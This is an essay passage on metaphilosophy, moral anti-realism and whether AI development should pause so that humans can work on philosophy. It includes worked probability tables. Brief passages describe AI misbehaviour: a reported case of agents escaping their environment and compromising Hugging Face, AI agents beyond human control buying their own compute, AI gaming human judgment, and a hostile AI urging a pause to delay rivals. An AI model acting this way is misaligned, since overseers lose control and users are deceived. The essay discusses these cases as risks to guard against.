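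Chris Heathwood (2009) rejects the parallel between moral and epistemic facts in *Moral and Epistemic Open-Question Arguments*. He thinks epistemic facts can be explained in ordinary descriptive terms. Roughly, it is reasonable to believe something if your evidence makes it likely. If Ana said her evidence makes it very likely that her assistants feel pain, it would be odd for her to ask whether it is reasonable to believe that they do. But if she said that deleting them would prevent the most suffering, she could still sensibly ask whether deleting them would be right. Moral facts therefore seem to involve something extra, which an anti-realist can reject without rejecting facts about evidence.

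This is a good reply where people agree on what the evidence makes likely. But evidence makes a hypothesis likely only in combination with a starting probability. Let *H*₁ be the hypothesis that anything organized like a human brain has experiences, and *H*₂ the hypothesis that only living brains do. Suppose that the evidence *e* so far fits both equally well. Bayes' rule then gives

P(*H*₁ | *e*) / P(*H*₂ | *e*) = P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂).

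The evidence doesn't change the odds for someone who started out thinking *H*₁ nine times as likely as *H*₂, or for someone who started with the opposite odds. Heathwood's account needs a standard for good starting probabilities, which again raises Dai's 2010 puzzle about why the universal prior seems objectively wrong.

DiGiovanni makes a similar point about tautologies, which are statements that are true whatever the facts. A tautology doesn't by itself require anyone to be certain of it, because that also takes a norm, though a very obvious one. He thinks we can find such norms by looking at our deepest attitudes, just as we can find our basic moral attitudes. Someone who understands the word "bad" but can't see why suffering is bad is mistaken by our standards rather than about language. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of rightness is compatible with anti-realism. If so, an anti-realist can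 accept Cuneo's parallel but reject his conclusion by explaining both kinds of norm in terms of attitudes.

In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), the error theorist Jonas Olson accepts that his arguments also threaten reasons for belief, if those reasons are supposed to bind people regardless of what they want. But he denies that this is self-defeating. If an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, the conclusion is true even if nobody has a binding reason to believe it.

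Sharon Street accepts that there are reasons for action and reasons for belief, but holds that both depend on our attitudes. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she argues that something is a reason for you if your judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons. Some standards are part of making such judgments at all. For example, if you see no reason to do what you know is necessary to reach a goal, you don't really think you have to reach it. In *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009), Street argues against attitude-independent reasons for belief as well.

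On Street's view, Ana can make mistakes by her own standards, and so can reflect badly. But Street also accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer, would have reason to do so. If he thought about digital minds for a thousand years, he might become better at torturing them without making any error that more reflection could correct.

These replies suggest a simple way for an anti-realist to resist the inference from correct reasoning to correct morality. A method can be correct in the sense that it tends to lead to true answers, and the fact that it does so doesn't oblige anyone to use it. An anti-realist can therefore believe that there are better and worse ways to investigate whether a program feels pain, and still deny that there is an independent truth about what we owe it. However, this kind of correctness isn't available for the moral part of the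 question, the part many people most want to defer.

### "Realism about rationality"

People in AI alignment have also debated whether there is a correct way to reason. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described one side in *Realism about rationality* (2018). People with this mindset expect to find a simple but powerful theory of intelligence in general. Ngo, who was skeptical, listed several beliefs that he thought went with it. One is that some kinds of moral reasoning are just correct, as in mathematics. Another is that idealized reflection on our values would converge, without depending much on morally arbitrary factors.

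Participants in this debate often contrast momentum with evolutionary fitness, and realists about rationality expect good reasoning to be more like momentum. Physicists can define the momentum of a slow-moving object as its mass times its velocity. Fitness is also a useful concept, but what makes a beetle fit depends on many details of its body and surroundings.

Whether a simple theory can describe the correct methods of philosophy is a separate question from whether their correctness depends on people's attitudes. A beetle's fitness is complicated but doesn't depend on our opinions of the beetle, whereas people invented the simple, exact rules of chess. Philosophy might therefore have correct methods that no simple theory describes. People could then still do philosophy wrong, but Dai's hope of understanding it as well as we understand mathematics would probably fail. Philosophy might also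 have an exact method that is correct only for people who accept its standards.

DiGiovanni is sympathetic to realism about rationality, but he thinks there is a substantial chance that superintelligent agents won't converge on one decision procedure. His evidence is that well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in problems like Newcomb's. This disagreement is some evidence against there being a single correct answer, though people also disagreed for a long time about questions that turned out to have one.

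### Whether the standard should be human-like philosophy

Carlsmith avoids assuming there is a correct way to do philosophy. He wants AI to do "human-like" philosophy, meaning the kind humans would endorse on reflection. He chose this term over "good" or "correct" because he thinks it plausible that at least some philosophy, especially in ethics, depends on contingent features of humans.

His example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case. Even people who share the same values might refine them differently and reach different verdicts. But we may still care that an AI extends our values by our own method, just because it is ours, even though we might not be able to say exactly what that method is. Teaching an AI this kind of philosophy might be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching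 it mathematics.

Carlsmith contrasts this with arguments about whether a new technology is safe. Different alien species would plausibly come to argue about safety in similar ways, because some ways lead to better predictions than others. It is less clear that anything would lead them to a common view about pigs.

He also expects many of the lessons of moral anti-realism to apply outside ethics. For example, when science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer about whether some old concepts still apply, and it may depend partly on whether we are disposed to keep using them. Suppose neuroscientists found that what we call pain is three separate processes, and that Ana's assistants have one of them. There might be no fact about whether the assistants feel pain, even though the question had seemed purely factual. If Carlsmith is right, we can't assume that moral anti-realism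 leaves every other question about digital minds with an answer independent of our dispositions.

An AI could be highly competent by its own standards and still fail by Carlsmith's. It might extend concepts in a somewhat inhuman way, which he calls "schmilosophy". Like "schmonesty", this could be safe in most cases but not in the most unusual cases, and digital minds will probably raise many of those.

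This standard gives people something specific to fear without assuming that philosophy has a correct method, but it has two weaknesses. First, what humans would endorse "on reflection" depends on the idealization procedure, so people still have to choose one. Second, different humans might endorse different kinds of philosophy, as Carlsmith accepts. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned with, and he doesn't try to answer it. That is reasonable in an essay on how to make alignment work, but anyone who defers a moral question on behalf of humanity has to give some answer.

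### Three senses of "correct"

The objection is easier to assess if we separate three things that people might mean by correct philosophy:

- It is *independently correct* if it is correct regardless of anyone's attitudes.
- It is *endorsed* if it meets the reasoner's own deeper standards.
- It is *uncorrupted* if it is free of faults that almost anyone would recognize, such as manipulation or inconsistency.

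Reasoning can meet one standard of correctness and fail another. Suppose a company that rents out servers secretly pays for Ana's AI to persuade her to keep her digital assistants. Her reflection is corrupted, whatever the truth about digital minds. Now suppose nobody manipulates her, but her AI assumes that moving a program to another machine destroys one mind and creates another. If Ana would reject this assumption once she understood it, conclusions based on it aren't endorsed, even if they are consistent. Finally, suppose that Ana and her colleague Ben both reflect by standards they fully accept, and she decides to keep the assistants while he decides to delete them. If neither has made a mistake by their own standards, only an independently correct standard could show that one of them is wrong.

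Dai often seems to have the independent kind of correctness in mind. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he writes that you never really know when you have arrived at "a correct answer". His complaint about philosophers who take both boxes is also most naturally read this way. But much of his case needs only a weaker sense of "correct". The table shows the weakest sense that would support each claim.

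| Claim | Weakest sense that supports it |
|---|---|
| Manipulation could ruin a long reflection. | Uncorrupted |
| A good future requires right answers to hard moral questions. | Endorsed |
| An obedient AI could lead its user to conclusions that she would reject if she understood how she reached them. | Endorsed |
| AI could be much worse at philosophy than at science. | Endorsed |
| All of humanity could reflect carefully, agree and still be wrong. | Independently correct |
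| People who reflect well enough should reach the same answer. | Independently correct, unless their deeper standards happen to agree |

Dai's argument has three premises: a good future needs right answers, only a few routes lead to them, and each route is likely to fail. The first premise doesn't require moral realism. The other two don't either, if "right" means what people would endorse by their deeper standards. Whether or not moral facts exist, competition can cut reflection short, an AI can learn the wrong lessons from philosophers, and powerful people can become careless.

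### Why freedom from obvious faults isn't enough

It would be convenient if the objection needed only uncorrupted reasoning, since people with very different metaethical views can agree that manipulation and inconsistency are bad. But a process can be free of both and still settle very little. Consider three claims about a million suffering copies of one program:

- Equal suffering counts equally.
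- Each copy's suffering is separate.
- The copies' suffering shouldn't outweigh that of a town.

Suppose each copy suffers as much as a person and the town has a thousand people. Then the three claims can't all be true, but consistency rules out only one of the 2³ = 8 combinations of true and false. Three people could each give up a different claim and all be consistent.

Consistency is also too weak a test for ordinary knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of great age. The hypothesis that it was is consistent, so something other than inconsistency has to count against it. He argues that people who treat philosophy as a purely formal skill can't explain how humans know as much about philosophy as they do.

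Someone who denies moral truth may also wonder why they should care about consistency. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith asks why people who think they are free to do whatever they want should keep trying to systematize their ethical views once this becomes difficult and uncomfortable. They could instead do whatever seems best in each case. He finds two common answers unsatisfying. One is that people simply prefer their values to have a neat structure.

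The other is that inconsistent people can lose money. Suppose Ana prefers assistant A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader could charge her a dollar for each swap and bring her back to where she started, three dollars poorer. But Ana could protect herself by refusing to trade. DiGiovanni points out that this kind of argument may limit what someone chooses over a series of trades, but it doesn't show what they should choose when they choose only once. Permanently deleting a mind may be a one-time choice of this kind.

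So an anti-realist who wants to keep most of the objection has to rely on standards that people endorse. Most people endorse consistency to some extent and have views about which intuitions to trust and how much a theory's simplicity should count. A consistent chain of reasoning can therefore still be bad by the reasoner's own standards.

### What the objection loses without independent correctness

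The most important loss is the expectation that good philosophers will agree. Suppose first that a yes-or-no question has one correct answer, and that Ana and Ben each find it with probability *p*, independently. They agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which is 82% if *p* is 0.9 and approaches 100% as they improve. Now suppose that each of them is looking for the answer their own standards support, and that there is a 30% chance that these standards support opposite answers. The probability that they agree is then

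0.7 × [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] + 0.3 × 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is about 63% if *p* is 0.9 and only 70% if they never make a mistake. The 30% is invented, but any real difference in standards would limit agreement in the same way.

This changes what the evidence about human philosophers shows. Their disagreement about ethics looks like failure if there is one correct answer, because some of them must be wrong. But if correctness depends on each philosopher's standards, some of them may disagree without anyone being wrong. The experiments on the order of cases are still troubling, because hardly any philosopher endorses a standard on which the order should matter.

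An anti-realist also can't say that humanity might be wrong after a reflection that met everyone's deeper standards. Suppose this reflection led everyone to agree that digital minds don't matter. A realist could still call this a terrible mistake. An anti-realist who cared about digital minds could oppose the conclusion by their own standards, but couldn't say that the others had missed something.

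Some of the "metaphilosophical uncertainty" may disappear too. The commenter who told Dai that alignment researchers are mostly anti-realists suspected him of confusing uncertainty with indecision. You are uncertain when a question has an objective answer that you don't know, and indecisive when you can't choose between incompatible ways of reasoning. The two can feel alike, but research can only help with uncertainty.

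Suppose Ana can't decide how much weight to give intuitions about cases and how much to give simple theories. If one weighting is correct, or if her own deeper standards favor one, more thought may reveal it. If neither is true, no amount of reflection will find the answer, and at some point she will have to choose. The commenter therefore thought Dai might be overestimating how hard metaphilosophy is. But Ana can't easily tell which situation she is in, so she has reason to investigate before treating the matter as a choice, and to avoid letting an AI make that choice for her without her noticing.

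The same commenter thought he would probably be satisfied with the resulting philosophy if alignment researchers labeled the training data and solved alignment thoroughly. That expectation is reasonable for someone who shares the researchers' standards. It would do little to reassure someone who believes in objective moral reasons, or who belongs to a philosophical tradition the researchers had never studied.

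Dai can keep part of the stronger objection without proving realism, because he only needs a real chance that some philosophical methods are independently correct. Someone who thinks this is 20% likely has some reason to worry that all of humanity could reflect and agree on the wrong answer, though they should give that worry less weight than a realist would.

If we can't expect people to agree after reflection, the future could also disappoint them in a way that better philosophy can't fix. Suppose humanity reflects perfectly and ends up divided into ten equal groups with different values, each controlling a tenth of the universe. If each group sees no value in what the others do with their shares, the future achieves only 10% of its potential value by each group's standards, even though nobody has made a mistake. The groups could raise that figure by bargaining if they wanted different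 kinds of resources.

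## Slowing AI development or investing in philosophy

Groups with different values can bargain only once they know what they want, and finding that out takes time. Dai thinks humanity clearly shouldn't attempt the transition to advanced AI now. He would have everyone stop developing more capable AI, probably for decades. People would use the time to raise human intelligence, work on metaphilosophy and find ways to make AI better at philosophy. They would resume development only after searching patiently for anything that might overturn their plans.

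### Why Dai would have humans go first

Dai wants to leave more philosophy to humans even though he thinks they are bad at it. One of his reasons is that humans have at least apparently made philosophical progress over the long run. He also thinks they are better at philosophy, relative to their technical skill, than current AI systems are. This ratio matters because new technology keeps raising philosophical questions that somebody has to answer. If human philosophy is still too slow, he would slow down technology in general, and a pause in AI would set a precedent for that.

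Dai expects raising human intelligence to speed up the work, with each cohort of more intelligent people giving it a large boost as they grow up. If the enhancement happens before birth, for example through embryo selection, this would take decades, because nobody conceived during a ten-year pause would be older than ten when it ended. Greater intelligence also might not help much with philosophy, as Dai's own impression of cryptographers suggests. More intelligent people could also build AI faster, so the plan works only if the pause holds while they are growing up.

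### What would have to be true for a pause to help

Governments would first have to agree on a pause and enforce it. *Stop AI now* outlines a rough sequence in which the United States decides to stop, reaches an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then the rest of the world joins. According to the post, this will probably take a long time, because AI development is like a train that keeps moving after the driver slams on the brakes. The United States could pause more quickly on its own, though it would still have to get through domestic politics. Even someone who wants to pause later therefore has a reason to start negotiating now.

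People would also have to spend the time on philosophy. If they spent ten years building faster chips instead, they would end the pause with the same moral questions and the means to build a much more powerful AI. The philosophical work would have to be possible without better AI, and AI developers would have to use the results. Ord told Dai in 2025 that he saw little desire for this kind of work among people in the field. He thought they probably wouldn't let it affect how they deploy AI unless philosophers also put a lot of effort into meeting the right people and persuading them to take it seriously.

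### What it costs to wait

Waiting has a cost even if everything goes to plan, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity's prospects in the meantime. Suppose the probability of such a catastrophe is *c* per year, the pause lasts *n* years, and it raises the expected value of the future, if humanity gets through those years, by a proportion *r*. Then the pause is worthwhile if

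(1 − *c*)^*n* × (1 + *r*) > 1.

For example, if *c* is 0.1% and *n* is ten, waiting reduces expected value by about 1%, so the pause is worthwhile if it raises the value of the future by more than about 1% in relative terms. If the future would otherwise be 8% as good as the best feasible one, which is within MacAskill's range, the pause only has to raise this to about 8.08%. The table shows the break-even gain for other assumptions.

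| Catastrophe risk per year | Gain needed from a ten-year pause | Gain needed from a thirty-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.5% | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| 1% | 10.6% | 35.2% |

So a pause of several decades is cheap if the world is fairly safe without advanced AI and expensive if it isn't.

The calculation leaves out people who would die during the pause from diseases that advanced AI might have cured, which matters a great deal to anyone who gives priority to people alive today. It also leaves out lost economic growth. In the discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one argument against stopping AI is that it would shut off the source of nearly all growth. A commenter replied that even if AI got no more intelligent after 2027, people would keep adapting it to uses such as robotics, and growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year. The calculation also leaves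 out the main benefit that most supporters of a pause have in mind, a lower chance that AI kills or disempowers everyone.

The pause could also make the future worse. Suppose it has a 10% chance of producing philosophical progress that makes the future a fifth better. That is an expected gain of 2%, twice what a ten-year pause needs at the lowest risk in the table. But if it also has a 10% chance of leaving an oppressive world government in place that makes the future a fifth worse, the expected gain disappears. So although waiting loses little expected value, supporters of a pause still need a reason to expect the extra time to do more good than harm.

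### Whether short pauses achieve most of the good

MacAskill also wants to slow AI down, but he would pause when AI reaches roughly human level. He and Dai argued on the Effective Altruism Forum about how the benefit of a pause depends on its length. MacAskill's main concern is an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He suggested that the value of stretching this period grows at most like the logarithm of its length. If so, going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, since

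log(12/6) = log(20/10) = log 2,

and the shorter extension is far easier to achieve. He thinks the benefits of longer pauses probably fall off even faster than this. Research usually has diminishing returns, nobody can do better than to solve a problem completely, and even a short pause keeps people from being taken by surprise.

Dai gave three reasons why later years might be worth as much as earlier ones, or more. One is that a near-best future may require people to solve several problems, all of them correctly. To illustrate this, he supposed that the chance of solving one problem after a pause of *x* years is

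*f*(*x*) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10),

and compared this with the chance of solving four such problems, *f*(*x*)⁴. The table works out both and adds a case with ten problems.

| Length of pause | One problem | All of four problems | All of ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 52% |

With one problem, the first decade of a pause does the most good. With four, the second decade is worth slightly more than the first, and with ten, the third is worth the most. These results assume that one unsolved problem ruins everything. If the value of the future were instead proportional to the number of problems solved, the benefit of a pause would follow the one-problem column however many problems there were, and MacAskill would be right about the shape of the curve.

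Dai's other two reasons are the cohorts of more intelligent people and the possibility of a threshold at which humanity understands enough to make a good decision about AI, such as to wait until the total risk is acceptable. If there is one, the last bit of progress before it would be extremely valuable. This is plausible, but nobody knows how far away the threshold is, so this argument gives no particular reason to prefer a thirty-year pause to a three-year one.

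### Whether to pause now or later

Another participant told Dai that a pause would plausibly be ten times as useful if it came when AI was capable enough to help with the problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He suggested that people could use an early pause to build the institutions for a later one and set a precedent. They could also make AI more useful for philosophy in that time, so that the later pause would achieve more. He granted that if humanity has the willpower for only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

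His main argument against waiting is that he expects AI to speed up technology much more than philosophy unless people make a special effort to prevent this. People who waited for better AI would then begin their pause with more urgent questions and assistants that were poor at answering them. He also thinks early opportunities are disappearing. For example, people could use a pause now to try to persuade AI companies to consider building AI that wants to do what is good but is uncertain what that is. This may be harder once companies have decided what kind of AI to build.

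The dispute depends largely on how much AI would speed up reliable philosophy. If AI let philosophers make progress ten times as fast, a one-year pause with AI would achieve as much as ten years without it, but waiting for that help would gain nothing if AI only let them write ten times as much. Models' improving scores at judging arguments are some evidence for waiting, and even Dai has acknowledged that AI could speed up philosophy more than science, which often has to wait for experiments. He still objects to simply handing these problems to AI, because gaming human judgment may be easier for it than making real progress.

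A participant in Dai's discussion with MacAskill suggested that MacAskill might think even mediocre AI philosophy could be better than the alternative, though the participant agreed with Dai that a pause would be best. On this view, the people who will make the decisions are far worse at philosophy than the best philosophers, and current AI already reasons better about philosophy than the general public does. Dai wondered whether AI systems would give very different answers to different people. If a leader's favorite model gives the answers he wants, its average skill at philosophy doesn't matter much.

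An early pause might also make a later one less likely. If nothing had visibly gone wrong and the pause cost a lot of money, voters might refuse to repeat it. Dai's case for several pauses assumes that people would come to see the first as a success, which probably requires it to have produced visible results.

### AI systems that advise people to stop

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), Dai suggests that AI systems might themselves argue for a pause. They might be strategically competent enough to see that they are still too unskilled at alignment, philosophy or strategy for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, to be safe. They might then convince humans to pause, or help them do it. Someone who trusted AI systems of about human ability, but not their successors, could try to bring this about by making those systems better strategists.

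A commenter thought an AI would need only good general reasoning to advise people on whether to slow down. It could observe that the most relevant experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track, and conclude that people should slow down unless they want to take a big risk for faster breakthroughs. It wouldn't need to solve any philosophical problem to give this advice, just as a medical student doesn't need to know how to operate to tell that she isn't ready to.

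But developers could train an AI not to recommend a pause. In the comments on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, one reader worried that companies might use reinforcement learning to make models very biased against accurate assessments of the risks of scaling up. A company that profits from more capable AI would be tempted to do this. Dai warns that increasing strategic competence could also backfire if the systems aren't aligned. It would make a hostile AI more dangerous, and such an AI might recommend a pause only to delay its rivals.

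When someone asked Dai how he would spend a billion dollars on AI labor if there were no pause, he said that good strategic advice might be even more important than good philosophy. He would start by asking the AI what questions he should ask. He added that leaders wouldn't necessarily think to do this, or trust the answers. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he had hoped that problems most people overlook might be easier to explain to future AI advisers. He recognized that this also depends on AI being competent at philosophy, since many of these problems are philosophical.

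### Problems that leaders can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release an AI, or let others release one, while it looks unsolved. One example is a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release an AI without pausing to solve them. Dai's list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the need for AI to be philosophically competent.

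Dai concludes that work on very legible problems may do harm. Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it solves the one problem its leaders understand, and that solving it will take ten years. A few philosophers are working on a problem the leaders don't understand. They have a 5% chance of solving it each year, which gives them about a 40% chance of solving it before the release. If more researchers join the company and it solves the legible problem in six years, the philosophers' chance falls to about 26%. But if someone explains the philosophical problem to the leaders, they will wait for a solution to that too. Dai therefore thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

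Dai had the idea while trying to understand why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers to do this. He realized that he really wanted them to work on the problems nobody sees, initially by making others see them. A commenter pointed out that someone could join Anthropic and explain those problems to its staff. Dai agreed and hoped Carlsmith would do so. Carlsmith's later essay on building AI that does human-like philosophy is roughly this kind of work.

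A critic doubted Dai's premise, calling it the "halt assumption". Development continues even though unsolved alignment problems are already visible. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expected competition to make leaders release an AI even if someone showed them that it had a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved safety problems. If the company in the example would release its AI after six years regardless, the extra researchers wouldn't bring the release forward and could only make the AI safer.

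Dai replied that the argument still works if one replaces "legible" with "actually likely to hold up a release". The revised argument is valid, but it may apply to few problems. Recent events give the argument some support. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leaders do sometimes stop when a failure is public and easy to understand, but philosophical mistakes are rarely either.

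There are other reasons to work on legible problems. Christiano has argued that they can be prerequisites for less legible ones. Researchers who learn to align current models may gain the skills to align much more capable ones. One commenter suspected that many researchers already choose problems that AI companies neglect but will care about by the time they release very powerful AI. These researchers may also expect problems to become obvious as AI improves, as some problems did after ChatGPT's release. Dai is less hopeful that philosophical problems will become obvious in this way.

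### What people who want to slow down are worried about

The statements from OpenAI that Axios reported in September 2026 are about whether people can control AI. They don't mention philosophical difficulty or whether people know what to ask of AI. Jakub Pachocki wrote that he believed "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that might operate beyond human control, earning money and buying their own computing power.

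Two people at one company can't speak for everyone who wants to slow down, and Dai's July 2026 essay connects a pause with humans' poor philosophy. But the reason for a pause matters, because one that rests on alignment and monitoring could end just when, on Dai's view, the philosophical problems became most pressing. Dai has criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that campaigns against building superintelligence, for concentrating on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. If someone made a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no further reason to wait, although nobody would have worked out what digital minds deserve.

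### Who works on the problem

Very few people work on AI's philosophical problems, and fewer still on metaphilosophy. In October 2025 Ord estimated that perhaps 50 philosophers engage with effective altruism or AI safety. He thought 99% of academic philosophers hadn't heard of the possibilities Dai had in mind, and probably wouldn't leave their current subjects if they had. Ord was dividing his own research time about equally between philosophical work and essays on AI scaling. He suspected the philosophy was generally more important, but the essays were in more demand and their progress was easier to show.

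Dai complained that alignment teams had almost no professional philosophical oversight, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. He knew of only one philosopher who worked in alignment or closely with its researchers, Amanda Askell at Anthropic, but the philosopher who had moved full-time into AI safety told him that at least a few others were working on alignment there. Dai's comparison is a little unfair, because physicists have settled theories for the engineers to use. He admitted that philosophers don't, and took this as a further sign that civilization isn't ready.

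Forethought is the research group most visibly interested in the subject. In its *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and Moorhouse discuss illegible problems and whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. Bentham's Bulldog, who proposed the ladder of AI graders, was a visiting scholar at Forethought. In a forum discussion, one reader considered the group's work a kind of metaphilosophy, but another said it wasn't what Dai means by the word. The group has mostly asked whether AI can do philosophy and what follows if it can, whereas Dai wants someone to explain what doing philosophy well consists of.

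A little money has also gone into this work. In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* announced $25,000 in prizes, with the research group AI Impacts as a partner. He argued that people make wiser choices when they understand more and can draw on deep, wise thinking, and that AI will automate more kinds of thinking. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries. Rudolf Laine won the largest prize, $7,000, for essays on wisdom and AI, and Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay on finding good concepts. Chris Leong won $4,000 for essays on training wise AI, and Gabriel Recchia won $3,000 for asking whether people should just build more datasets.

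The competition's ninety entries suggest that a small prize can attract interest, but a competition doesn't pay anyone to work on a problem for years. A participant in the discussion between Dai and MacAskill said he was exploring whether to start a grantmaking program for philosophy and metaphilosophy. Such a program could make a noticeable difference because the field is so small, but its grantmakers would have to decide which philosophers to fund without a settled account of what good philosophy is.

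### Whether the work is too hard

The philosopher who had moved into AI safety thought Dai's questions were important but very intractable. To understand one, you have to read and think deeply about at least ten papers, and probably many more. A serious attempt at an answer takes a book, which few people will read. You probably won't be confident in your answer, and if you are, other philosophers will reject it because their basic intuitions differ. Parfit spent decades trying to settle ethics and metaethics in *On What Matters*, but convinced few philosophers. In population ethics and decision theory, there are proofs that every answer has some unpleasant implication. The philosopher therefore preferred to work on other problems and leave these until AI could help.

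Someone replied that if the problems are so hard, people should slow AI development, because otherwise they won't solve the problems in time. Either inference can be reasonable, depending on how hard the problems are. Suppose people have five years before advanced AI arrives, and a pause would give them ten more. The table shows the overall chance of solving a problem with and without the pause, for several invented yearly chances.

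| Chance of a solution each year | Solved in 5 years | Solved in 15 years | Gain from the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | 3 points |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 38 points |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 point |

A pause in AI development helps most with problems of middling difficulty. It does little for problems that people would solve anyway or would hardly ever solve. If metaphilosophy is among the hardest problems, as its history might suggest, a ten-year pause would probably end without a solution. But raising the chance of a solution by even one percentage point could justify the wait if a solution would more than double the value of the future and the annual risk during the pause were only 0.1%.

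Dai has since come to agree partly with his critic. He no longer necessarily wants philosophers to attack these problems directly, because so few are available. He would rather they first explain the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. The critic agreed that this would be valuable, but mainly because it would make people more likely to use future AI to solve the problems, rather than because it would lead them to slow AI down.

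### Whether Dai sets an impossible standard

Another critic worried that Dai and others would define the task so broadly that nobody could complete it, then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with major downsides, such as an AI pause. He thought that getting every philosophical question exactly right was either impossible or, in most cases, required superintelligence. He argued that people could probably capture 80% or 90% of the future's value much more easily, through a mixture of philosophy, politics and trade between groups with different values. He wanted metaphilosophy to have a much narrower scope, and Dai to show why solving it is so important.

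It is fair to ask when a pause would end. If AI development may not resume until people have solved metaphilosophy, and nobody can say what a solution would look like, the pause has no end. Dai's condition that people first find the most important considerations is similarly vague. A government would need more definite goals, such as AI that reliably detects bad arguments, or an agreed way to keep decisions about digital minds reversible.

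A reader who shared some of Dai's pessimism answered that the field should diversify, with most people working on problems that look tractable and a few considering whether everyone had gotten it all wrong. He asked whether the critic thought even one full-time worker on metaphilosophy was too many. The critic said he objected only to the enormous scope, not to some work on metaphilosophy. The reader thought that narrowing the scope too early would force people back into the strategies they were trying to replace. Neither disputes that a few people should work on metaphilosophy, and these grounds easily justify paying them, but a worldwide pause needs a much stronger argument.

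The same reader also thought Dai should rename the subject. He said people bring their prejudices about philosophy to the word "metaphilosophy" and tend to avoid anyone who uses it. If Dai is right that the most urgent task is to make the problem legible, this objection is practical as well as a matter of taste.

### Whether more philosophy would do harm

One critic told Dai that the world might need less philosophy, because intellectuals have often been the most fervent believers in detailed systems such as communism, while ordinary people took them less seriously. He compared philosophy to technology for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used to steer one toward Earth. He preferred broad rules that have worked well in many circumstances, such as protecting democracy and free speech and preventing anyone from locking in their ideology. People can follow these rules without knowing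 exactly why they work.

Dai thought AI safety might be an example of the danger. Careful thinkers warned about powerful AI, and some of the people who heard them founded companies to build it. He found it plausible that this thinking had done more harm than good so far, but blamed the harm on carelessness and the pursuit of status. He said he had warned Yudkowsky that a plan to race to build the first safe AI was unlikely to succeed and would probably backfire.

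When asked for examples of philosophy's influence, Dai cited social Darwinism as bad reasoning that had made the world worse. He also blamed a shallow idea of natural rights for Sun Yat-sen's attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a democratic republic almost overnight, though the republic had many other problems. But he credited philosophy with spreading the idea that people should be uncertain about morality, which he said was partly why AI researchers now rarely propose to build one true morality into an AI.

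The critic suspected that this account relied too heavily on the word "careful". Dai can call philosophy careful if it helped and careless if it did harm, but a funder has to tell the two apart in advance. Dai accepts that a little philosophical thinking may be worse than none, and he doesn't try to push random people into it. The objection therefore counts more against a large, indiscriminate investment in philosophy than against a small group that studies how philosophy goes wrong. It also counts against acting quickly on whatever that group concludes.
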